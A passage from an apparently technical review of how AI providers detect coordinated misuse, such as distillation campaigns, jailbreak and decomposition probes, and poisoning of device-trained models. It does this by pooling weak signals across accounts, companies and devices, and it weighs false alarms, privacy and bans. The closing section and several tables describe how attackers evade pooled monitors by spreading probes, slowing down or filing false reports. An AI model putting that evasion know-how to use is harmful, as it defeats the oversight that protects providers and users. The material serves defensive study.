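
The advisory contains at least one error. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. The agencies also say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's report from the same month describes attempts to copy Fable by only one developer, Zhipu, which gave up on copying the model's hacking abilities.

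Outsiders can't easily judge such claims, because the companies hold the evidence. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for its attribution to Moonshot. OpenAI also did not reveal how many of the users it linked to Moonshot. Anthropic expresses high confidence in its attributions but publishes no false-positive rate for accounts, and neither company appears to have let an outsider check its links. If just 1 per cent of the 24,000 accounts in the February case were included by mistake, 240 innocent customers would have been accused of fraud. The disclosures also cover only campaigns that the companies found, so they can't show what share of campaigns is caught by linking accounts.

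### Sharing between companies

An attacker can spread a campaign across several companies as well as several accounts. Zhipu allegedly copied the hacking skills of another American developer's best model and used Claude mainly to grade the answers. Neither American developer's records would have shown the whole operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that attackers increasingly use more than one company's models.

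Suppose the 100 weak probes of the earlier example are split evenly among four companies. If the companies keep their combined chance of any false alarm at 1 per cent, the chance that at least one of them detects the campaign is only 33 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for a single company that sees all the probes. Adding the four companies' standardised sums and dividing by two would restore the 75 per cent. The companies would need to share only one number per group of accounts, not their customers' prompts, but they would first have to agree on which accounts form the group, which requires a shared identifier such as a payment card or a network address.

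The three US agencies recommend this kind of comparison across model developers, cloud platforms and the services that resell access to several models. They also suggest that each company watch for customers who use far more than their subscription would normally allow and for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage. Some companies already share information. Reports from other companies helped Anthropic attribute the February campaigns, and OpenAI passed its July findings to government channels and to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety.

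Competition law is one obstacle to sharing information between companies. The Slop, a news site that cites people familiar with the discussions, reports that AI companies are unsure what antitrust guidance allows them to share and would like clearer direction from the US government. The government has proposed a centre for exchanging such information. A White House memorandum from April 2026, which the think tank CNAS (2026) discusses, recognised industrial-scale copying as a threat. Uren was unimpressed by the measures the government announced that month, which were to share information, develop good practice and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

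The companies also have commercial reasons to limit what they share. Detailed indicators can reveal who a company's customers are or how its detectors work, and attackers can read anything it publishes. In a case involving fake dating apps, Anthropic published the operators' web domains and a network address but gave the details specific to the app stores only to Apple and Google. Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly lists an address that belongs to a university or a popular VPN, customers who use it could lose access to several services at once.

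## Pooling reports from many devices

A company can see every request to a model it runs on its own servers. When the model runs on a phone, car, camera or sensor, as in the Chinese tax fraud described earlier, the company sees only what the device reports.

A device can send several kinds of report. Raw inputs contain the most evidence, but they take a lot of bandwidth and expose users' photographs, speech or location. A suspicion score reduces each input to one number. A fingerprint, like those Blacklight makes from images, lets a server recognise near-copies on different devices without storing the inputs. The shortest report is a single bit that shows only whether the score was above a cut-off. If a camera scores ten 100-kilobyte images a second, the raw images take up about 86 gigabytes a day, one-byte scores less than a megabyte, and single bits about an eighth as much as the scores.

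A device can also add up its own scores and send the total once an hour. This loses no information if the server only computes the sum over all devices. But the total hides isolated high scores, so a defender who also wants to catch rare, strong probes needs a count of scores at each of several levels.

### What short reports lose

Suppose again that innocent scores follow N(0, 1), that probes score higher by a small amount m, and that the group contains only probes. If the device sends a 1 for every score above the innocent median, an innocent event produces a 1 half the time and a probe does so about 0.5 + 0.4m of the time. The bit has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the shift is about 0.8m standard deviations, compared with m for the full score. The number of events needed is inversely proportional to the square of the shift, so it rises by a factor of 1/0.8², or about 1.6.

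For a cut-off c that a share a of innocent events exceed, the factor is

a(1 − a) / φ(c)²

where φ(c) is the height of the normal curve at the cut-off. A small shift pushes many scores past a cut-off near the middle, where the curve is high, but few past one in the tail. The table shows this factor for very weak signals, along with the number of probes needed to catch 75 per cent of campaigns when m is 0.3 and the false-positive rate is 1 per cent of groups.

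| Report for each event | Events needed, relative to full scores | Probes needed at m = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full score | 1 | 100 |
| Two bits (four score levels) | 1.13 | 114 |
| One bit, split at the median | 1.6 | 160 |
| One bit, for the top 1% of scores | 14 | 960 |

Devices that report only their own alarms discard most of the evidence about a weak, widespread campaign. A single bit reporting whether a device's score is above the median also loses some evidence, but a second bit recovers most of that loss if the cut-offs are at the median and about one standard deviation on either side.

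A high cut-off is better when probes are rare but strong. In the earlier example of 100 probes among a million events, with a shift of 3.5, bits marking scores above the median would show an excess of only 0.1 standard deviations, and bits marking the top 1 per cent would show only 0.9. With bits marking scores above 4.5, the defender could detect the campaign. A defender who doesn't know which kind of campaign to expect can collect bits at several cut-offs, including one or two very high ones.

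### Adding privacy noise

Even one bit can reveal something about a user, for example that their phone processed an unusual image at a particular time. Randomised response protects the user by making each bit unreliable. The device sends the true bit with probability

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and the opposite bit otherwise. The number ε sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε means more noise. At ε = 1, the device sends the true bit 73 per cent of the time, so either report is at most 2.7 times as likely under one true value as under the other.

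The server can still estimate the total, because devices send the wrong bit at a known rate. But at ε = 1, the noise shrinks the difference between probes and innocent events to 46 per cent of what it was. For the median bit, this multiplies the number of events needed by 1/0.46², or about 4.7. The factor is 1.7 at ε = 2 and 17 at ε = 0.5. In the example with m at 0.3, the defender would need about 760 probes at ε = 1 instead of 160.

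Noise does far more damage when alarms are rare. If 1 per cent of innocent events cause an alarm, randomised response at ε = 1 raises the share reported as alarms to 27 per cent, and nearly all of those reports come from events that caused no alarm. The number of probes needed rises from 960 to about 65,000.

Repeated reports also weaken the protection, because the values of ε add up. To keep the total at 1 over ten reports, a device would have to send each bit with ε = 0.1, which multiplies the number of events needed by about 400. If the device instead added up its ten scores and sent one noisy bit showing whether the total was above its median, that bit would provide about 85 times as much evidence as the ten separate ones when the signals are weak.

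### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of many reports without seeing any of them. Each pair of devices agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its report and the other subtracts. Suppose devices A, B and C want to report 1, 0 and 1. A and B share the number 17, A and C share 5, and B and C share 8:

- A sends 1 + 17 + 5 = 23.
- B sends 0 − 17 + 8 = −9.
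- C sends 1 − 5 − 8 = −12.

The server adds these and gets 2, the correct total. Real systems use much larger random numbers and wrap the results around a fixed range, so that each message by itself looks random. They also need a way to recover when a phone goes offline halfway through, because otherwise its random numbers would not cancel.

Revealing only the sum doesn't fully protect a phone's report, because a server that obtains one total with the phone and another without it can subtract them. Adding noise prevents this, and much less is needed when the server sees only the total than when it sees each report. With 1,000 devices and ε = 1, randomised response adds an error with a standard deviation of about 30 to the estimated number of ones. If the devices jointly add noise to a securely aggregated count, a standard deviation of about 1.4 gives the same protection against anyone who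 sees only the result.

Hiding what each device sent hampers investigation more than detection. Investigators can't repeat Javed and Paxson's check of removing one computer and running the detector again. The defender also has to choose the groups before collecting the reports and can't later regroup devices that turn out to share a network or a software version. Asking for separate totals by region and version would help, but totals for smaller groups reveal more about their members.

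Secure aggregation can also add up rows of numbers. Each device can send a row of zeros with a 1 in the position that matches its score level, and the sum shows how many devices were at each level. Higher criticism can use these counts, so it works with secure aggregation.

### Worms and bulk mail

Researchers in network security were already pooling evidence across machines two decades ago. A computer worm is a program that breaks into one machine and then sends copies of itself to others. As Singh, Estan and colleagues (2004) explain in *Automated Worm Fingerprinting*, a monitor on one machine can detect an attack on that machine but can't tell that it is part of a large outbreak. Their system, Earlybird, looked for content that was both common and widely spread:

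1. It turned each 40-byte stretch of a network packet into a fingerprint and kept about one fingerprint in 64.
2. It counted how often each fingerprint appeared within 60 seconds and set aside those that passed a threshold of 3.
3. For these, it counted the different addresses that sent and received the content, and raised an alarm when both counts passed 30.

Earlybird chose fingerprints by their last six bits, so it kept the same stretch of content every time that stretch appeared. Devices in a fleet could use the same rule. If each device sampled its fingerprints at random instead, two devices that saw the same content would rarely report the same part of it.

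Counting addresses reduced false alarms. In one traffic recording, more than 1,000 strings passed a threshold of two senders and two receivers within ten minutes. At a threshold of 30, only five or six did, and two of those were live worms. With the higher threshold, detecting Slammer, one of the fastest worms, took up to five seconds instead of up to one.

During eight months on a university network, Earlybird detected every worm outbreak that appeared on public security mailing lists. It also raised false alarms on innocent content that spreads in the same way, including spam, popular BitTorrent downloads, and more than 2,000 standard mail and web headers that the operators had to exempt. Earlybird could not detect a worm that appeared less than once a minute, because it cleared its first count every 60 seconds. The live test used a single sensor that watched the traffic of about 5,000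 machines, so it shows the value of pooling across machines but does not test reports from the machines themselves.

The Distributed Checksum Clearinghouses pool reports from many mail systems, which have relied on them since the winter of 2000–2001. A participating mail system computes checksums, which are short fingerprints of a message, and sends them to a server with the number of recipients. The server replies with the total number of recipients all participants have reported for each checksum. If the total is above the mail system's own threshold and the sender is not on its list of wanted bulk mail, the system can reject the message. The main checksums ignore small changes such as a recipient's name.

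O'Reilly's *Distributed Checksum Filtering* contrasts DCC with Razor and Pyzor, whose participants exchange checksums only for messages already identified as spam. That reduces traffic, but it resembles a fleet in which devices report only their own alarms. In DCC, a message's count can rise before any participant recognises it as spam.

The project suggests that DCC might detect 88 per cent of spam, because it marks 70 per cent of mail as spam and 80 per cent of mail may be spam. This is weak evidence, because the 80 per cent is an assumption and the calculation also assumes that everything DCC marks is spam, although legitimate newsletters are bulk mail too.

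Checksums don't keep messages completely private either. The Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse's manual, *DCC*, says that someone who already has a message can find out whether a participating system has received it, so it advises participants not to report mail they know to be private. Image fingerprints from phones would carry the same risk if outsiders could compute and look them up.

### False reports

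Attackers often rehearse on their own devices, which they can stop from reporting or alter to send ordinary scores. In the tax fraud, the attackers had already modified the phone. Pooled reports are therefore more likely to reveal an attack when it reaches other people's devices than while the attacker is preparing it.

A dishonest device can also inflate a total. A DCC user can send a million reports of one message or a single report that claims a million recipients. According to the DCC manual, this is not a serious problem, because a high count shows only that a message is bulk mail, and participants already have to list the bulk mail they want. A security team that treats a high count as evidence of an attack doesn't have this safeguard. Singh and colleagues describe how an attacker who had seen an unreleased document could simulate a worm containing parts of it, so that Earlybird would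 block the document when its owner tried to publish it.

The simplest protection is to cap each device's report. Suppose 10,000 devices each send one score, and the server raises an alarm when the sum reaches 233, which is 2.33 standard deviations above normal. Without a cap, one device could cause a false alarm by reporting 1,000. If the server limits every score to between −3 and 3, an attacker needs about 78 devices to raise the expected sum to the threshold. The same number of devices reporting −3 could hide a campaign that would otherwise just reach the threshold.

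One-bit reports limit how much each device can influence the pooled result. If each bit shows whether a device's score is above the median, an attacker would need about 233 devices to cause a false alarm. About 23 would be enough if the bit shows whether the score is in the top 1 per cent, because so few innocent devices send a 1. But an attacker would find it difficult to suppress these top 1 per cent alarms, since a dishonest device can withhold only its own.

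Caps protect large fleets less than they seem to. The number of dishonest devices an attacker needs grows only with the square root of the fleet's size, so in a fleet of a million devices with a cap of 3, the attacker needs about 780. That is less than 0.1 per cent of the fleet, compared with 0.8 per cent of the smaller fleet.

A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest reports, for example 5 per cent at each end, and averages the rest. This raises the number of devices needed in the first example from 78 to about 130, and honest reports need to cover only about 3 per cent more events to make up for the loss. But if a campaign reaches only a few devices, the server discards their high scores. Trimming therefore suits a weak campaign across the whole fleet better than a strong one on a few devices, for which it is unsuitable.

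Trimming also conflicts with secure aggregation, because the server needs to sort individual reports, which secure aggregation hides. A cap can still work if each device attaches a cryptographic proof that its hidden number is within the allowed range, though this takes more computation.

Neither method helps if an attacker can register fake devices. Adding seventy-eight fake phones is easy if anyone can register one, so the server needs evidence that each report comes from a genuine device, such as a secret key stored in its hardware. Even with a key, the report could still be false, because the owner of a genuine phone may be able to alter what it measures.

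Patient attackers can also avoid extreme reports. *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (2026) describes a similar problem in systems where many devices jointly train a language model: dishonest devices can send harmful updates over many rounds while imitating normal training statistics. The proposed defence looks for unusual divergence between several models. In simulations, it detected poisoning earlier than two existing methods. However, the defence protects model training and does not pool evidence of evasion attacks.

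### Tests on machine-learning devices

A literature search found no study that measured pooled attack detection on a real fleet of devices running machine-learning models. The closest system, *Nazar* (Hao, Karayanni and colleagues, 2023), pools one-bit reports to find accidental problems such as bad weather or a faulty camera. After each prediction, the device checks whether the model's confidence is below 0.9 and sends the result as one bit to a central log, with details such as the time, location and device.

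The server then looks for conditions under which devices send unusually many flags. In one small example, two phones submit five entries. Both entries from snowy weather have flags, but only one of the three from clear weather does. Flags are three times as common in snow, so snow becomes the leading explanation. The server then removes narrower explanations, such as "snow in New York", that add nothing to the broader one.

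Individual flags were unreliable. On an even mixture of normal and altered images, their best F1 score, a measure that combines missed detections and false alarms, was 0.73 out of 1. After pooling, the server sorted the images by cause perfectly in seven of eight weather scenarios and scored 0.87 out of 1 in the eighth. Hao and colleagues ran this test on simulated weather and emulated devices, with 16 devices at each location by default. An attack would probably be harder to find, because weather affects many images in the same obvious way, while attackers try to avoid detection.

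Nazar's automatic response could also make an attack worse. Once it finds a cause, it adjusts the model to be more confident on the affected images, which are then flagged about as often as normal images. If the images came from an attack, this could stop the warnings without correcting the model's answers. One phone might also create a false cause, because the default rules count log entries rather than separate devices. A security system would do better to follow Earlybird, which counts different addresses.

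Work from 2025 and 2026 has concentrated on single devices or local networks. Sateesan and Dushku (2026), in *TERMon*, built a hardware monitor that checks eight simple measurements of a model's input, internal activity and output. In tests where the attacker did not know about the monitor, it flagged 16.1 per cent of successful images from a strong gradient attack but only 1.3 per cent from a simpler one, while wrongly flagging 1.03 per cent of normal images.

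If flags were independent, pooling would help greatly against the strong attack. With a threshold of three flags, a group of 32 images from that attack would cause an alarm about 90 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for 32 normal images. Detecting the simpler attack would take about 20,000 images, assuming the difference between 1.3 and 1.03 per cent is real. With 3,233 attack images in the test, that difference could easily be due to chance.

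TERMon pools flags over time on one device, mainly to detect lasting faults such as corrupted model weights. Its basic rule raises an alarm when two of the last three judgements are flagged. Sateesan and Dushku calculate that a stricter rule, four of the last six, would cause one false alarm per 9.2 million normal judgements. A device that makes one judgement a second would then raise a false alarm about every three and a half months. A fleet of 10,000 would raise about 94 a day, so a central team would still need to pool the alarms or set a higher threshold.

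Some devices run only the first part of a model and send the intermediate result to a nearby server, which finishes the calculation. The server can examine that result without having the original input. However, *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) points out that most detectors assume a noise-free connection, so the defender has to allow for transmission noise when deciding whether a result is suspicious.

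*AegisMCP* (Zhan, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025) monitors several devices together in smart homes where a language-model agent controls locks, cameras and online services. It records which tools the agent uses, which new tool providers the agent installs and where the agent sends data, but not the content of the messages. It looks for suspicious sequences, such as a series of permitted actions that ends with data going to an unfamiliar address. In tests on an emulated home and a small set of physical equipment, it raised alerts in under a second and outperformed monitors that examined only network traffic.

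Each such monitor protects a single home. If the same malicious tool provider appeared in 100 homes on one day, each monitor would have to recognise it separately. Homes could instead report fingerprints of newly installed providers to a shared count, much as mail systems do with DCC. Popular new products would also spread quickly, so the count would need a list of known providers. It would also be as open to false reports as any other shared count.

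## False alarms and the response to an alarm

Campaigns are rare, so even an accurate pooling detector can raise far more false alarms than true ones. A service has to decide how many false alarms it can accept and what it may fairly do to the people in a flagged group.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose a service tests 1,000,000 groups a day, and 10 of them are campaigns. Its detector catches 90 per cent of campaigns and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent groups. This produces 9 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. In general,

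share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. The table keeps the detection rate at 90 per cent.

| Innocent groups flagged | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 8% |
| 9 in 1,000,000 | 9 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 90% |

Perfect detection would add only one real alarm a day, so the false-positive rate matters much more than the detection rate. Any given group is almost certainly innocent even before the test, so the absence of an alarm barely changes the probability that it is innocent.

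Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this calculation to a small computer network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, and treated every ten records as one event. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every intrusion could flag only about one innocent event in 100,000. If it flagged one in 1,000, only 2 per cent of its alarms would be real. Several of the detectors he reviewed had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, although a few came close to what he required.

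Those detectors are now more than 25 years old, but the effect of false alarms on staff is still a concern. Axelsson found no experiments with security staff, so he relied on studies of people who run power stations, mills and ships. These suggested that most operators would stop trusting an alarm system by the time half its alarms were false.

Pooling makes a strict threshold more practical. With normally distributed scores, m at 0.3 and a group that contains only probes, catching 90 per cent of campaigns takes about 212 probes at a false-positive rate of one group in 1,000, and about 345 at a rate of 9 in a million. Making false alarms more than 100 times rarer therefore takes about 60 per cent more probes. But if the attacker stops at 212 probes, the stricter threshold catches the campaign only 53 per cent of the time.

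### Why published rates are hard to compare

A false-positive rate means little without its unit. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 innocent requests a day, in 100,000 conversations of ten requests each, and pools the conversations into 1,000 groups of 100. If false alarms are independent, three detectors with different rates can disturb the same number of people:

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Innocent conversations affected |
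|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of requests | 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| 1% of conversations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1% of groups | 10 | 1,000, if the service restricts everyone in a flagged group |

Reviewers would much prefer the group detector's ten alarms, but innocent users would be no better off. This is also why comparing TwinGate's rate per request with the clustering monitor's rate per conversation required a conversion.

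Axelsson calls the choice of unit the "unit of analysis" problem. On his network, a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 means one false alarm a day if the unit is an event of ten records, but ten a day if the unit is a single record. The time period matters too, since a detector that tests each group every hour has 24 chances a day to raise a false alarm for each group.

A single paper may report false alarms in more than one unit. While choosing settings for their two-phase detector, Lee and colleagues found that the second phase flagged 2 per cent of innocent sequences. Their later figure of 6 per cent is for individual queries, so the difference doesn't show that the detector got worse.

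### Testing many groups at once

A defender who tests a million innocent groups and flags every one with a p-value below 0.01 will flag about 10,000 of them. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (2017) notes that, without correction, running enough tests will almost certainly produce a false discovery even when there is nothing to find.

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of any false alarm by the number of tests. To keep that chance to 10 per cent a day across a million groups, the defender flags only groups with p-values below one in 10 million. This limits false alarms even if the groups' scores are related, but the defender misses many weaker campaigns.

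Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of flagged groups that are innocent. For m groups and an acceptable share q, their procedure has three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most q·i/m.
3. Flag that group and every group with a smaller p-value.

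At a cut-off a, at most about a·m innocent groups should fall below it by chance. If r groups fall below it, the share of false alarms among them is at most roughly a·m/r. The procedure uses the loosest cut-off that keeps this estimate at or below q.

Benjamini and Hochberg give an example with 15 comparisons from a trial of two heart attack treatments. The five smallest p-values were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0019, 0.0095 and 0.0201. At a level of 5 per cent, the Bonferroni cut-off is 0.0033, so only the first three differences are significant. Under Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure, the limit for the fourth p-value is 0.0133, so the fourth difference, which concerned deaths, is also significant. The fifth p-value is above its limit of 0.0167, and the remaining ten are also above theirs.

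In the example with ten campaigns among a million groups, suppose each campaign sends 345 probes. A Bonferroni correction at the 10 per cent level catches about 65 per cent of the campaigns and raises a false alarm about once every ten days. Limiting the false discovery rate to 10 per cent catches about 79 per cent, with roughly one false alarm a day. On a day with no campaigns, every alarm is false, so both methods allow a 10 per cent chance of any alarm.

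Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests. Tests on groups that share accounts or react to the same news story are not independent, so the defender can't assume the result holds.

### Testing a continuous stream

The procedure also needs all the p-values at once, but a monitoring service has to make decisions as groups arrive. Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, point out that rerunning the procedure as p-values are added can keep changing past decisions. A defender could instead divide a fixed error allowance among all future tests, but each test's share, and its chance of detecting an attack, would shrink towards zero.

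Alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine proposed in 2008, treats the allowance as a budget. Each test costs something, and each alarm earns some of the budget back. This is possible because a false alarm makes up a smaller share of a longer list of alarms. Javanmard and Montanari (2015), in *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate*, developed two procedures that need only the record of past decisions. One of them, LORD, belongs to a family of rules that maintain

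(α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T) / max(1, R) ≤ α

where α₁ to α_T are the p-value cut-offs used so far, R is the number of alarms and α is the target rate. With a target of 10 per cent, the cut-offs may add up to 0.1 before the first alarm and to 0.5 after five alarms.

Online control of the false discovery rate can fail when campaigns are rare. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues, 2021) describes "alpha-death", in which a long period without alarms uses up the budget for false alarms and pushes the cut-off so close to zero that the detector can no longer find anything. The paper's solution is to gradually give less weight to old tests and old alarms, so that the cut-off never falls below a fixed minimum. Giving old alarms less weight also limits the opposite problem, in which many past alarms add so much to the budget that the detector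 then makes a series of bad decisions.

With a target of 10 per cent, a memory of about a million tests and a smoothing constant of 1, Rebjock and colleagues' formula allows a minimum cut-off of up to one in 10 million. At that minimum, a service that runs a million tests a day would get a false alarm about every ten days even if there were no campaigns. They also adapted their rules to tests that depend on recent ones, which matters when a defender tests the same group hour after hour.

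All these methods need accurate p-values. Robertson and colleagues note that if innocent events produce small p-values slightly too often, the false discovery rate can rise in the same proportion. Such errors are hard to notice at very strict cut-offs. To be 95 per cent confident that no more than one innocent group in 10 million has a p-value below the cut-off, the defender would have to test about 30 million innocent groups and get no alarms.

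### Innocent traffic that looks coordinated

Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms that arise by chance, but some innocent groups really do resemble campaigns and can exceed almost any threshold.

A class working on the same assignment can cause a false alarm. Two hundred students on a computer-security course may open accounts in the same hour, connect through one university network and ask a chatbot similar questions about phishing. Their requests form a cluster with many moderately high scores, and the shared network and sign-up times seem to link the accounts. The defender can check whether the accounts split a task between them or repeat it. Students usually each ask about the whole assignment, while accounts in a decomposition attack may each ask about a different part. This check wouldn't clear the students if the defender suspected a jailbreak campaign, because accounts in such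 a campaign normally repeat requests too.

A popular prompt template can make the detector count the same evidence many times. Suppose the template's wording raises each request's score by one standard deviation. If 100 people paste it, the standardised sum rises by 10, although the 100 scores contain little more evidence than one. The defender can score the shared text once, then judge only what each user added.

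Automated retries can create a feedback loop. A program that receives an error may resend its request every few seconds, perhaps with a new timestamp, producing a series of near-copies. If the service refuses one of them as suspicious, the program may try again, which adds to the count of similar requests that led to the refusal. Counting a request and its retries as one event prevents this.

Frames from a fixed camera caused most of Blacklight's false alarms, and checking the order of the classifier's answers removed most of them. Lee and colleagues attribute the remaining false alarms on ImageNet to images with overlapping backgrounds. A service could also compare each known camera's traffic with its past traffic.

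Users behind one company network, VPN or mobile carrier may share an IP address. If 1,000 people each send one mildly suspicious request every ten days, their shared address produces about 100 such requests a day. A limit of five a day would rarely flag an address used by one person, but it would flag the shared address every day. The defender should compare the count with what that many people would normally produce.

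Giotsas and Fayed's *One IP address, many users* measured this effect at Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites. The study covered addresses that internet providers share among hundreds or thousands of customers, often without the customers' knowledge. On average, 7 per cent of requests from these addresses looked automated, compared with 13.1 per cent from other addresses. Yet websites using Cloudflare rate-limited the shared addresses three times as often, probably because legitimate traffic from many people added up. Users in developing regions are likely to be affected most, especially in Africa and South Asia, where more people share each address.

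Giotsas and Fayed trained a classifier to recognise shared addresses, mainly by the variety of devices and destinations in their traffic. It was right 98 per cent of the time on addresses kept out of training, although the correct answers came from public records and network measurements rather than from the providers themselves. Comparable measurements for classes, prompt templates and retries do not seem to exist. (Any allowance for innocent groups also gives a campaign somewhere to hide, a problem for the next section.)

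### Choosing a response

A service can respond to an alarm in many ways short of a ban. These responses differ in how much they harm innocent users and how much an attacker can learn from them.

| Response | Cost to an innocent user | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Staff may read private requests | Nothing until the service acts |
| Closer monitoring | The service keeps and examines more of the user's data | Nothing directly |
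| Slower service | Delays, especially for automated work | Possibly that the account is under suspicion |
| Identity check | Time and personal documents; some people can't pass | That the account is under suspicion |
| Refusal | One lost answer | Which request triggered the detector |
| Immediate ban | Loss of the account and perhaps of work | Roughly which request triggered the detector |
| Delayed ban | The same loss, unless a review clears the user first | Much less about the trigger |

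The best response also depends on the attack. A limit of one request a minute would hardly affect someone who reads each answer, but it would stretch a query-based attack of 10,000 queries to about a week. It would do little against a decomposition attack that uses five requests. A delayed ban gives staff time to correct a mistake, but it also lets a real attacker send more probes.

Delaying the response to an alarm is an old idea in intrusion detection. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every signal is too costly when few users are hackers, but that ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" instead.

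OpenAI has used several of these responses for requests about cybersecurity. Its *Cyber Safety* describes the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026. Automated monitors sent suspicious traffic to a less capable model, and users could see in a notice or in their request logs which model had answered. Innocent users could keep working, but attackers could also tell that the monitors had reacted. Users could regain full access by verifying their identity through a programme described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* as a way to give trusted users stronger capabilities. OpenAI acknowledged that the monitors could flag legitimate work and planned to check individual requests instead of whole accounts in most cases.

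OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a stronger response for newer models. If a business customer's suspicious activity exceeds set thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily cut off access while it reviews the activity. The customer has to contact support to get access back before a seven-day period ends.

### Why a weak alarm justifies review but not a ban

Of the 1,009 daily alarms described earlier, 9 are real. If each review takes 20 minutes, checking every alarm would require about 42 full-time reviewers. For illustration, we can assume that each review costs $20, stopping a campaign prevents $10,000 of harm, each group has 50 accounts, and a wrongful ban costs an innocent user $200.

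Reviewing every alarm costs about $20,000 and prevents $90,000 of harm if the reviewers recognise all nine campaigns. Banning every flagged group would prevent the same harm but cost 50,000 innocent users $10 million. At these costs, review is worthwhile if at least one alarm in 500 is real, while an automatic ban breaks even only if half are real. Even then, half of the banned groups would be innocent, which many people would consider unfair whatever the savings.

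Reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise 90 per cent of campaigns and wrongly confirm 1 per cent of innocent groups, they will confirm about 8 campaigns and 10 innocent groups a day, so more than half of the bans based on their verdicts would still be wrong. A second check with the same accuracy would leave about 7 campaigns a day and one innocent group every ten days, but only if its errors were independent of the first reviewers' errors. A second reviewer who reads the same prompts may be misled in the same way, so the second check should use other evidence, such as payment records.

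Axelsson's concern about false alarms applies here too. Reviewers who find nothing in 99 cases out of 100 may start to dismiss the one that is real. The defender can send them only the alarms with the strongest evidence and monitor the other suspicious groups more closely, since later evidence may clear a group or confirm the suspicion.

### Guilt by association

Even a correct alarm about a group may provide little evidence about a particular member. Suppose half the accounts in a flagged group belong to a campaign whose probes score, on average, 0.3 standard deviations above the innocent average (m = 0.3). One account has sent a single request, which scored one standard deviation above the innocent average. Its likelihood ratio is e^(0.3 − 0.045), or about 1.29, so the chance that the account belongs to the campaign rises only from 50 to 56 per cent.

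Pooling is most useful when individual events contain very little evidence, which is also when a pooled alarm least justifies punishing an individual account. Before banning an account, the defender needs evidence specific to it, such as a distinctive link to the operator or requests that clearly serve the campaign's goal.

Some current practices can penalise people for other people's activity. OpenAI asks businesses to send a separate identifier for each of their users. If a business does so, OpenAI may cut off only the affected user, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may cut off the entire organisation, so one attacker could interrupt the service for all the business's other users. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* describes a related case, in which a person's account is in good standing but their organisation is on hold because of unusual activity. The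 person can ask for a review of the organisation.

### Keeping data for detection and appeals

Pooling signals over weeks requires a record of everyone's activity. Storing only scores or fingerprints makes this less intrusive, but if the service deletes the requests that led to a ban, neither the user nor the reviewer can check whether the ban was justified. One compromise is to keep full requests only for flagged groups and delete them when the appeal period ends.

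For business customers with a zero data retention arrangement, OpenAI blocks individual requests in addition to its other measures. It may still restrict a user or the whole organisation after enough suspicious activity, so it presumably keeps some count of flagged requests. Joining the trusted-access programme does not automatically give a customer zero data retention.

Anthropic lets banned users log in to file an appeal, delete their account or export their data, though it may restrict the export depending on the violation. It also warns on its help page that replies are taking longer than usual. A slow appeal can cause much of the same harm as a permanent ban for someone who needs the account for work.

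### Evidence on wrongful suspensions

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives some of the best available figures. From January to June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The overturned bans were about 11 per cent of appeals and 0.4 per cent of all bans. For the second half of 2024, Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) lists 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals, which were about 4 per cent of appeals and 0.1 per cent of bans.

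The number of bans has risen quickly from the 1.45 million that Anthropic reported for the second half of 2025. The higher share of successful appeals could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously or banned accounts for different reasons.

These figures don't measure any detector's accuracy, because they include bans for every reason, such as opening an account from an unsupported country, and some appeals may concern bans from an earlier period. The 0.4 per cent probably understates the share of wrongful bans, because many innocent users may never appeal and reviewers may wrongly reject some who do. The 11 per cent probably overstates it, because innocent users have more reason to appeal than people who know they broke the rules. The two percentages give a range of 42,000 to about 1.2 million wrongful bans out of 11.4 million.

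A service could narrow this range by reviewing a random sample of its bans, whether or not the users appealed. If careful reviewers found 10 mistakes in 1,000 bans, the error rate would be about 1 per cent, give or take 0.6 percentage points. Reporting the results separately for bans based on pooled evidence would also show whether linking accounts catches more innocent people than judging each account alone.

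## How attackers adapt, and the limit on any pooling defence

Most of the detection rates reported so far are for attackers who did little to prevent their signals from being pooled. An attacker who knows roughly how a detector combines evidence can change the campaign, but nearly every change has a drawback for the attacker.

| Change | What the defender loses | What the attacker pays |
|---|---|---|
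| Fewer probes per identity | Evidence in each account's history | More accounts |
| Slower pace | Evidence that expires before the next probe | Time |
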